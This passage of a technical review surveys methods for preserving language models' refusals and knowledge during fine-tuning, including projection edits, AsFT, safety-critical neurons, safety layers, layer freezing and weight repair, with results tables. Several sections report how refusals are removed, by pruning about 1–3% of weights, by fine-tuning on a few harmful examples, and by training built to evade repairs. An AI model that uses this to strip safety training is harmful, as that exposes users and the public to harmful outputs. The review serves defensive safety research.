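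2. They find the directions that these inputs hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. Here P is the projector onto these free directions, not the protected ones.
3. They calculate an edit of the form ΔP and add it to W.

If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero and (W + ΔP)K₀ would equal WK₀, so the matrix's outputs for all the sampled facts would stay the same. In practice, the eigenvalues are small but not zero. A separate penalty discourages changes to facts from earlier edits.

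Fang and colleagues made 2,000 false edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the false answer, and the last shows how often its answers about similar subjects remained correct:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrase | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
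| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Projection helped a lot, but accuracy on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 percentage points. The guarantee covers only the sampled inputs. A similar subject can produce an input close to the edited subject's, including in the directions the edit is free to use.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same results on Llama 3, with 99.3% success on the edited prompts and 69.0% on similar subjects. The method worked less evenly on newer models. In Llama 3.2 1B, edits succeeded 91.7% of the time, and accuracy on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

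They also continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000, and long sequences of edits weakened general abilities and refusals of harmful requests. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the projector comes from a single fixed sample of knowledge. The edits must also share a limited number of free directions, and only a penalty protects earlier edits from later ones.

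### Staying close to an alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use a direction in the opposite way. They subtract the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version to get an alignment direction d. Fine-tuning may move freely along d, but it pays a penalty for the part of the update ΔW that points anywhere else:

penalty = λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖, with C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

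Four chat models were fine-tuned to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to 43.1% of malicious requests on average, compared with 7.6% after AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was almost the same, at 88.3% and 87.8%. Penalising movement along d instead did not reduce harmful answers.

This is a large benefit, but it may not depend on what d represents. Yang and colleagues report that harmful updates have an average cosine of 0.0006 with d, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and they take the smaller number as evidence that d encodes safety. But the penalty on departures from d covers 99.99996% of a harmful update's squared length and 99.993% of a random one's, so it restrains almost any movement. Their ablation doesn't test a penalty on departures from a random direction, which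 would settle whether the benefit depends on what d represents.

If the penalty restrains learning in general, it should sometimes lower accuracy on the new task. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found this on school mathematics with two models. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 19.7% accuracy with AsFT and 41.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, while Gemma-2-9B reached 36.6% and 69.8%. But Qwen-2.5-7B did better with AsFT. Yang and colleagues had also seen a small gain on the same kind of problems with Llama 2, so the effect on accuracy seems to depend on the training setup.

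### Do safety subspaces carry only safety?

A protected subspace is most useful if it contains what the old skill needs and little that the new task needs. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). For each weight matrix, they took the change from the base model to the aligned one and used its top k singular directions, U, as the candidate safety subspace, with the projector P = UUᵀ.

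They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. After fine-tuning, they kept only the part PΔ of the update Δ in a parallel projection, and only the rest of Δ in an orthogonal projection. One control used randomly chosen singular directions of the same alignment change, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

The table shows parallel projections in Llama 2 7B. The accuracy figures are for the model trained on mathematics, and the harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5, are for the model trained on harmful answers:

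| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Top quarter of alignment directions | 24% | 2.34 |
| Random quarter of alignment directions | 23% | 1.91 |
| Quarter of directions from a random matrix | 23% | 1.91 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

The three projections kept about the same share of the update's squared length, but the top directions had more effect on behaviour. These directions amplified both useful and harmful learning, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they are important for learning in general and not specific to safety.

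The amplification is not equal in this model, though. The top quarter accounted for 36% of the total rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random quarters. For mathematics, the shares were about 40% and 30%. The subspace may be somewhat more relevant to safety than to mathematics, though it is far from exclusive to safety.

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, then used orthogonal projections to remove selected directions from the finished update. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the top alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

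They also compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. It has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is max(k₁, k₂)/d for random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space. For example, a floor and a wall share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, so their overlap is ½. This is less than the ⅔ expected for two random planes in three dimensions, so it doesn't suggest a special relationship.

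All the pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates did not overlap the most in any layer of any model. A shared safety subspace should have made this pair overlap most, since the two updates push safety in opposite directions.

These results are strong evidence against one way of finding a safety subspace, but they do not rule out others. The directions in which alignment training moved the weights most may not be the ones where changes affect refusals most. The projector also multiplies the update from the left, which restricts which of a layer's outputs the update can change. Gradient projection memory and AlphaEdit multiply from the right, which restricts which inputs the update responds to. Two updates could affect the same outputs but respond to different inputs.

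Ponkshe and colleagues compared the activations produced by useful and harmful prompts and found that these also overlapped heavily. But their measure gives every main direction equal weight, so it could miss a difference along a single direction, such as the one that controls refusal. They also projected the updates only after training, whereas a model trained under the restriction from the start could have learned the task in another way.

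### Can training curve into protected directions?

A second objection is that even where a sensitive subspace exists, updates may not stay out of it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training on a new task can eventually move the weights along the sensitive directions even if it doesn't at first.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The old loss is a², so only a needs protection. The new task's loss is

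−b − ab

At the start, the slope of the new loss is zero for a and −1 for b, so the first step changes only b. Once b is above zero, raising a also lowers the new loss. In continuous training, a grows at a rate of b and b grows at a rate of 1 + a. After a short training time t, b is about t, a is about t²/2, and the old loss is about t⁴/4, so doubling t multiplies the old loss by about 16.

Springer and colleagues generalise this with what they call the alignment instability condition. Let g be the gradient of the new loss at the start, H the matrix of its second derivatives, F the Fisher matrix for a safety skill, and P the projector onto F's leading eigenvectors. The condition has three parts:

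1. A few directions account for nearly all of the skill's sensitivity.
2. The new task's gradient hardly points along them, so ‖Pg‖ is small.
3. The new loss is curved in a way that turns the path towards them, so ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least some positive number γ.

They also assume that the aligned model is optimal for the skill. After a short time t, the weights have changed by about −tg + (t²/2)Hg. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second term has one, so the change in those directions grows like t². Since the old loss is roughly quadratic, Springer and colleagues conclude that the damage grows at least like t⁴.

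The last step of the proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small. The law can therefore fail. For example, if the old loss is (a − b²/2)² instead of a², its slope and curvature at the start are the same, so all three parts of the condition still hold. But its minima now lie along a curve that training on the new task almost follows, so the old loss grows only like t⁸/64. An appendix on changing subspaces also requires the coupling to the new task to be stronger than the rotation of the sensitive directions, which matters in cases like this one.

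The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated Fisher matrices for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions were much more sensitive than the rest. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each finished update. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for harmful data and bad advice than for harmless data, with one exception. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

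They did not measure how damage grew over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested in language models. The overlap score cannot show whether an update curved into the sensitive directions or pointed along them from the start. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after training on either mathematics or dialogue summaries, even though Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning inevitably degrades safety.

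### Projecting at every step

The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, which does nothing to keep the weights out of the sensitive subspace. In the two-weight example, the new loss would otherwise change a, but if we project the protected direction out of every update, a stays at 0 however long training lasts. The old loss, a², therefore never rises.

The theorem therefore applies when someone checks once that a new task's gradient avoids the sensitive directions and then trains normally. It also applies to the early stages of training with a penalty such as EWC's, because the penalty has no slope until *a* has moved. It does not apply to orthogonal gradient descent, gradient projection memory or AlphaEdit, which restrict every update. Springer and colleagues did not test any of these methods.

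The projection has to apply to the actual step, not just the gradient. If the protected direction is (1, −1), a step along the projected gradient (1, 1) leaves the difference between the two weights unchanged. But Adam rescales each weight's step separately and could turn it into (1, 0.5), which changes that difference.

Projection also limits progress on the new task. At t = 1, the new loss is −1.81 without projection and −1 with it, because changing a would have lowered the loss further.

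A more serious problem is a poor estimate of the protected direction. Suppose we protect (0.98, 0.17) instead of (1, 0), an error of 10 degrees. The first step already has a small part along a, so the old loss grows like t² from the start:

| Training time | Old loss, no projection | Old loss, exact projection | Old loss, 10 degrees off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 0.0066 | 0 | 0.0041 |
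| 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.021 |

At first, the inaccurate projection does about ten times as much damage as no projection, although the damage is tiny. By the end, it does about one-fourteenth as much. Assuming an error of 10 degrees is optimistic for some methods of finding directions. For example, features from two sparse autoencoders can be more than 40 degrees apart and still count as a match.

The sensitive direction can also change during training, as it does when the old loss is (a − b²/2)². A projection fixed at the start holds a at 0 while b grows like t, so the old loss grows like t⁴/4. The fourth power appears again, this time because the projection is out of date. At t = 0.4, the old loss is 0.0064 with the fixed projection and only 0.00001 without any projection. Continuously recalculating the protected direction would keep the old loss at 0, but would require old examples or a good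 substitute for them.

Springer and colleagues are therefore right that a fixed projection can fail, and they say that projections would have to track the sensitive subspace. But their main theorem describes a different problem. The damage from using a fixed projection depends on how quickly the subspace rotates in real models, which they did not measure.

### Changing the coordinates

Kim and colleagues propose a different response to the finding that safety and general learning are entangled. Their method, WSR-Tune, first rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates and then freezes the most important ones:

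1. It runs harmful requests with safe refusals through the model and collects each layer's inputs.
2. It finds the main directions of these inputs, the columns of a matrix U, and rewrites the weights as W̃ = WU. Each number in W̃ describes how strongly one output responds to one of these input directions.
3. It scores each number by the size of its gradient on the safety data and freezes the top 10% in each layer.
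4. It trains the remaining numbers on the new task.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Training | Successful harmful requests | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
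| Important weights frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the benefit came from freezing important weights in the original coordinates. Changing the coordinates lowered the success rate by another 2.3 percentage points, but it also lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.4 points. Changing the coordinates had a larger effect in another test, which started from a base model with added safety training. With 10% of the weights frozen, the success rate was 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

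WSR-Tune also reduced successful attacks on Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma models, and mathematics accuracy rose slightly. These results show that restricting weights can preserve much of a model's safety while letting it learn a new task. It remains unclear whether the frozen numbers are specific to safety, because freezing 1% worked about as well as freezing 10%, and the main comparisons do not include random coordinates or a random choice of what to freeze. Kim and colleagues also chose a separate learning rate for each method, and the learning rate alone can affect forgetting.

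The curvature that Springer and colleagues describe cannot move the numbers that WSR-Tune freezes. But WSR-Tune usually freezes only some of the numbers for each input direction, and the others can still change how the layer responds to a harmful request. Gradient projection memory, by contrast, blocks every change in a layer's response to a protected direction. WSR-Tune also calculates its coordinates only once, before fine-tuning, so they may no longer match the layer's inputs after the earlier layers have changed.

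## Can a model's refusals be kept by protecting the parts that produce them?

Researchers have tested parameter protection more thoroughly on refusals than on any other behaviour of language models. Refusals are easy to recognise, and standard collections of harmful requests are available for testing. Several groups have looked for the weights, neurons or layers behind refusals and then either removed them or frozen them during further training.

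### Removing a small part of the model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusals and for little else. They worked with Llama-2-Chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and gave each weight w a score:

score = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

L is the model's loss on a given response, so the score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They scored the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. They then set to zero the weights that scored highest for refusals, except those that also scored high for ordinary answers.

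They also did this with directions instead of single weights. For each matrix, they found the output directions most active during refusals, discarded the part shared with ordinary answers, and removed what was left. The table gives results for the smaller model. Accuracy is the average over six tests of reasoning and language understanding:

| Removed | Plain harmful requests not refused | Accuracy |
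|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 58% |
| 0.86% of weights | 6% | 58% |
| 2.41% of weights | 92% | 51% |
| Up to 6 of 4,096 directions per matrix | 71% | 59% |

Removing under 3% of the weights therefore stops most refusals, but it also damages other abilities substantially. Three of the six tests offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%, and a fall from 58% to 51% loses a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing directions separated refusals from other abilities better. Removing 0.86% of the weights did not reduce accuracy, and the model refused plain requests almost as often as before, but attacks that add specially designed text to the request then succeeded 97% of the time.

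Wei and colleagues had to leave in place the weights that ordinary answers need. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores regardless of their other uses, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The part of the model that recognises harm was also hard to narrow down. About half of the 1,024 attention heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, but removing the most accurate heads was less effective at stopping refusals than removing selected weights.

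### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, suggest why so few parts might be enough. A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge. They propose that safety training only has to teach it to choose between complying and refusing, and to give it a few standard ways to refuse. If that choice is a yes-or-no decision, a small part of the network should be able to handle it.

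Li and Kim compared a model's activations for a harmful request with its activations for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. In safety-trained versions of three Llama models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal, while in versions trained only to follow instructions they were closer to those for the compliant answer. Li and Kim consider this evidence necessary but not sufficient to support the hypothesis.

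They then looked for the neurons and channels involved, scoring each one by

importance = variance of its activation × squared length of its outgoing weights

As before, Li and Kim calculated one score on refusals and another on ordinary answers. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weights have a squared length of 0.5, and its activation has a variance of 4 during refusals and 1 during ordinary answers. Multiplying the squared length by each variance gives scores of 2 and 0.5, and the difference of 1.5 suggests that the neuron matters more for refusals. Li and Kim also standardised the scores within each layer. By removing neurons with different combinations of scores, they sorted the model's units into four groups: safety-critical, utility-critical, complex (needed for both) and redundant.

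In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3% of the units were safety-critical. When the model had no system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation), removing these units raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 18% to 84%. Average accuracy on other tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% of the units raised the share of harmful requests not refused from 29% to 93% and lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%.

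These results show that refusals depend on a few units, but not that those units are enough to produce them. Protecting those units won't preserve refusals if other parts that refusals need are damaged. Li and Kim say that safety relies on these units but isn't built from them alone. They classed about 70% of Llama 2's units as complex, and refusals need those too.

### Freezing during ordinary fine-tuning

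Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so it is a realistic test of protection. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) identifies one candidate for freezing, a block of consecutive middle layers called *safety layers*, and introduces a method, SPPFT, that keeps them fixed during fine-tuning.

The search for the block first compares activations for pairs of requests. In the early layers, the activations for a harmful and a harmless request are about as similar as those for two harmless ones, and the difference grows in the middle layers. The search then makes the weights in a candidate block larger or smaller and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the block runs from layer 6 to layer 14.

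Li and Kim compared this method with their own and with a neuron-based method that Yiran Zhao and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers, or school mathematics problems. The table shows how often a second model, Llama Guard, judged the responses to harmful requests to be unsafe:

| Frozen during fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After mathematics |
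|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues' neurons, 0.4% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' neurons, 6.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Li and Kim's neurons, about 7% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Layers 6 to 14, 28% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Li and Kim's neurons, 28% | 8.2% | 10.3% |

Every method helped, but none kept the rate as low as the 2.4% measured before fine-tuning. With about 7% of the parameters frozen, two ways of choosing which neurons to freeze gave similar results on this test, although Li and Kim's did better on another set of requests. Freezing more of the network with the same method helped further.

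Models with frozen parts still learned. When Li and Kim doubled the number of training rounds for their method, its training loss was as low as ordinary fine-tuning's or lower. After training on Alpaca, the partly frozen model did about as well on ten other tests as one with nothing frozen.

It's less clear how much the choice of neurons matters, because Li and Kim did not freeze an equal number of random ones. They point out that LoRA and two other methods that train few parameters weakened refusals more than full fine-tuning did, so training fewer parameters is not enough to preserve refusals. But these methods add new weights that can change what the original weights receive, so freezing random neurons would be a closer comparison.

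The benefit was also smaller in other models. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses 33.9% of the time with only the first 12 blocks frozen, and 30.7% of the time when Li and Kim also froze their selected neurons. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, freezing the neurons as well lowered the rate from 80% to 70%, but it had been 45% before training. Li and Kim conclude that their method works best when a model already refuses reliably.

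### Do different searches find the same region?

A developer who wants to freeze a safety region has to know which weights belong to it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three criteria for such a region:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- **Locality:** changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
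- **Convergent identifiability:** searches that use different harmful requests arrive at the same region.

Earlier studies had mostly tested reliability and locality. Li and colleagues tested convergence by running each search on ten sets of harmful requests. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts found in every run divided by the number found in at least one.

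Suppose three searches select these weights:

- Search A: 1, 2, 3, 4
- Search B: 1, 2, 3, 5
- Search C: 1, 2, 4, 5

All three searches select weights 1 and 2, and together they select five weights, so the IoU is 2/5 = 0.4. But any two searches share three of their four weights. An IoU across ten searches is a strict measure because a single unusual search can remove a weight from the intersection.

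Li and colleagues tested Wei and colleagues' score, Wanda, Zhao and colleagues' neurons and NLSR, a method that looks for important weights in a LoRA update. They measured agreement before and after removing the parts that ordinary instructions also need:

| Search | IoU of safety regions | IoU without general-purpose parts |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' score | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
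| Zhao and colleagues' neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, two models | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Most of this agreement is far above chance. Two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have an IoU of about 0.005, and ten would have almost no weights in common. Wanda's selections may agree with each other more often partly because its scores depend on each weight's size, which doesn't change with the requests used in the search.

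The agreement drops in the second column because many of the parts that the searches consistently find also help with ordinary requests. Freezing the whole region therefore also freezes weights that a new task may need to change, while freezing only the safety-specific part relies on a selection that varies with the data.

Some of the variation is related to the subject of the requests. When each set contained only one kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs, Wei and colleagues' score and Wanda found more similar regions for sets with more similar meanings, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For Zhao and colleagues' neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

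The results on safety layers are mixed. The activations for harmful and harmless requests separated in the same middle layers for all ten datasets. But Li and colleagues could not reproduce the procedure for finding the exact limits of this block of layers. In Llama 2, changing the test questions moved the block's upper limit, and some sets of questions gave several possible limits.

Li and colleagues' study shows that finding one selection that works is weak evidence for a single safety region. It doesn't prove that protection is impossible, because two different selections might both preserve refusals, and the study did not freeze the selections and fine-tune the rest. Li and colleagues also say that their findings do not negate the success of these methods in particular settings.

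### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, looked for a depth in the network instead of choosing individual weights. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models from four families, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters each, on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. After training on 100 such examples, models that had refused more than 90% of harmful requests refused almost none.

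The damaged models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. Given a harmful and a harmless request, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and layer. But three base models without safety training separated the requests almost as well as their safety-trained versions. This ability therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining, so its survival doesn't mean that the effects of safety training survived.

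To find where refusals could return, they used a variation on causal tracing:

1. They gave the original and damaged models the same text.
2. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire residual stream with the original model's, and did so again for every token that the model generated.
3. They checked whether the damaged model refused, then repeated the procedure at other layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while replacing them at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. The layers after layer 15 could therefore still turn the right information into a refusal, even though fine-tuning had changed them too. This made the layers up to layer 15 look like the ones to protect.

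Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers, which included the point they had found, and repeated the fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. None of the other five models refused more than 3% with the corresponding layers frozen.

The frozen layers formed an isolated core, so they computed exactly what they had before. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama's activations again, refusals did not return until the replacement reached layer 27 or 28. Training had prevented refusals in a different way, by changing layers that had not needed protection before. In the other models, refusals returned two to nine layers above the frozen part.

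This is the clearest case so far in which a computation was preserved but its behaviour was not. Hase and colleagues had found a similar gap for facts, where tracing a fact to a layer did not show which layer to edit. Lee and colleagues' first experiment showed that good activations at layer 15 were enough to restore refusals with the later layers as they were. It could not show what would happen if training changed those later layers in a different way.

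Freezing all but the last one or two layers helped only some models keep their refusals. After training, four of the six models refused at most 13% of harmful requests, while the two OLMo-2 models kept between 33% and 96% of their refusals.

### Where freezing works

Freezing did much better with fewer harmful examples. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, with the range over three training runs. In the last column, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network:

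| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Chosen layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters for Llama, OLMo and Tulu, because freezing as many layers elsewhere was much less effective at preserving refusals. In Yi, freezing almost any large set of layers preserved them. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, doesn't help answer the question because small numbers of harmful examples did not reliably stop its refusals in the first place.

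The protection has a limit, though. In Llama, it still worked with ten harmful examples and had collapsed by 25. More examples also meant more training steps, so these results alone don't reveal which of the two caused the collapse. Another experiment separates them. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples each time but varied how many were harmful:

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, chosen layers frozen |
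|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The length of training was the same, so the number of harmful examples made the difference. The frozen model also learned the harmless task almost as well as the unfrozen one. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it could not protect against someone who can choose how many to include.

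Counting refusals may understate the benefit of freezing, which made some models less harmful even after they had almost stopped refusing in the usual way. Lee and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a recognisable refusal phrase. After training on 100 harmful examples, 30% of the frozen models' responses had no such phrase but Llama Guard still judged them safe, compared with 7% without freezing. Many of these responses repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing lowered the share of unsafe responses from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. In Llama, the share remained around 90%.

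### Repairing the weights afterwards

Another approach is to let fine-tuning change the weights and then remove part of the update. Lee and colleagues removed the two leading singular directions of each matrix's update. In four models briefly fine-tuned on harmful examples, this restored refusals to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never restored more than 26%, although it also removed less of the update.

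The repair became less effective as training went on. In one set of Llama runs, it restored refusals to 85% after one round of training but only 34% after eight. Training designed to evade the repair defeated it completely. The size of the leading directions relative to the rest did not reliably predict failure, because many updates that resisted repair looked like harmless ones by this measure.

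Lee and colleagues also tried a projection that favours the directions in which safety training had changed the weights. As with AsFT, the benefit could have come just from restraining the update, so they compared the projection with shrinking each update to the same size without changing its direction. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, projection restored refusals to 80–96%, and shrinking to 28–78%. The direction therefore mattered in this case, but much of the benefit came from making the update smaller. Against training designed to evade a weight repair, shrinking worked as well as projection.

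### Why the studies disagree

The evidence for safety layers came from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or on data with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). Lee and colleagues instead froze the published safety layers in four models and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. Afterwards, the models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, compared with more than 92% before training. Freezing an equal number of other layers preserved about as many refusals. The original result and the retest can both be correct, because training directly on harmful answers weakens refusals much more.

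But the content of the training data doesn't explain every disagreement. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and also trained the model on ordinary Alpaca examples, but the method still failed. After training on 50 examples, the model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 85% with 67% of its weights frozen. Li and Kim trained the same model on all of Alpaca and found that freezing helped.

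The two studies started from very different amounts of damage. The table compares results that count responses without a refusal phrase:

| Study | Training data | Frozen | Not refused, nothing frozen | Not refused, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10 ordinary examples | 67% of weights | 53% | 23% |
| Wei and colleagues | 100 ordinary examples | 67% of weights | 94% | 89% |
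| Li and Kim | 52,000 ordinary examples | About 7% of units | 5% | 3% |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 harmful examples | First 18 layers | 95–100% | 4–9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 harmful examples | First 18 layers | 100% | 99–100% |

Li and Kim argue that their method is much more robust than Wei and colleagues' because it survives training on all of Alpaca, while Wei and colleagues' fails after 50 examples. However, Li and Kim's model survived almost as well with nothing frozen. The training settings or the tests must have differed considerably between the two papers, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how hard each test was. A fair comparison would test both methods with the same training settings.

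The amount of damage doesn't fully explain the results either. Fine-tuning on five harmful examples almost completely stopped Llama-3.1's refusals, yet freezing its first 18 layers preserved them. This is possibly because those layers were isolated from changes elsewhere in the network. Wei and colleagues instead froze individual weights scattered through the network, and they suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old ones. The studies used different models, so we cannot separate this explanation from the others by comparing them.

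Zheng and colleagues' success with freezing the lowest six layers of Llama 2 fits the same pattern. They fine-tuned on only ten examples, and Lee and colleagues' freeze also worked on Llama-3.1 with ten examples.

### Teaching more neurons to refuse

If a model's refusals depend on a few neurons, an alternative to protecting those neurons is to make the model less dependent on them. SafeNeuron, a method from February 2026, takes this approach during safety training. It freezes the neurons that already contribute to safety, so other neurons have to learn to contribute too. Li and colleagues also use the name SafeNeuron for an earlier method by Zhao and colleagues, which looks for safety neurons in a finished model and freezes them during later fine-tuning.

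Spreading refusals over more neurons should make them harder to remove by switching off a small group of neurons, but it might not protect them from further training. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, more than half of Llama's layers stayed unchanged, and changes in the layers above them still stopped the refusals.

Li and Kim tested another way to choose which units alignment training changes. They trained only the 20% of Llama-7B's units that seemed redundant and left the rest fixed. Compared with full training, the model followed instructions about as well and did better at mathematics, but scored 33.7% instead of 37.8% on a broad test of knowledge. They taught it to follow general instructions rather than to refuse, so it remains untested whether safety training confined to those units would survive later fine-tuning.

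## Is it better to protect behaviour or features than weights?

Freezing more than half of Llama's layers did not preserve its refusals when it was trained on 100 harmful examples. A developer can instead let training change any of the weights but penalise changes in what the network computes, either in its outputs or in its internal features and directions.

### Output matching

In output matching, the developer keeps a copy of the original network, gives both networks the same inputs, and adds a penalty for any difference between their predictions:

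total loss = loss on new task + λ × average KL(original predictions ‖ new predictions)

Penalising changes in a network's outputs doesn't require finding out which weights or directions matter. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* (2017) is an early example of this approach, and Marek and colleagues used such a penalty in their experiments with English and Spanish.

The lemon network shows an advantage of protecting behaviour rather than weights. Freezing the lemon output's own weights could not prevent the damage from banana training and would block the repair, whereas a penalty on changes to the lemon scores allows it.

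The penalty covers only the inputs that the developer compares. Suppose every comparison picture is exactly as yellow as it is round. If training changed the score from 3 × yellowness + roundness to yellowness + 3 × roundness, all these pictures would keep their scores and the penalty would be zero. But a picture with a yellowness of 1 and a roundness of 0 would score 1 instead of 3.

### Does a change in outputs predict forgetting?

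The main evidence for focusing on outputs comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct both ways on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the model's results on six older tests, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks only by lowering those results.

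To look for the cause, they trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Two networks could therefore make very different predictions and both solve the task perfectly. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2. A network that keeps these probabilities has a KL divergence of 0 from the original. One that gives "0" a probability of 0.96 and the other even labels 0.01 each is just as correct, but its KL divergence is 2.08.

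Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much worse the networks became at recognising clothes, and fitted a curve to this loss for each possible predictor. R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for:

| What changed during fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the new task, by KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Predictions on the new task, by ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, with Fisher information as the weighting | 0.58 |
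| Weights, as a plain sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
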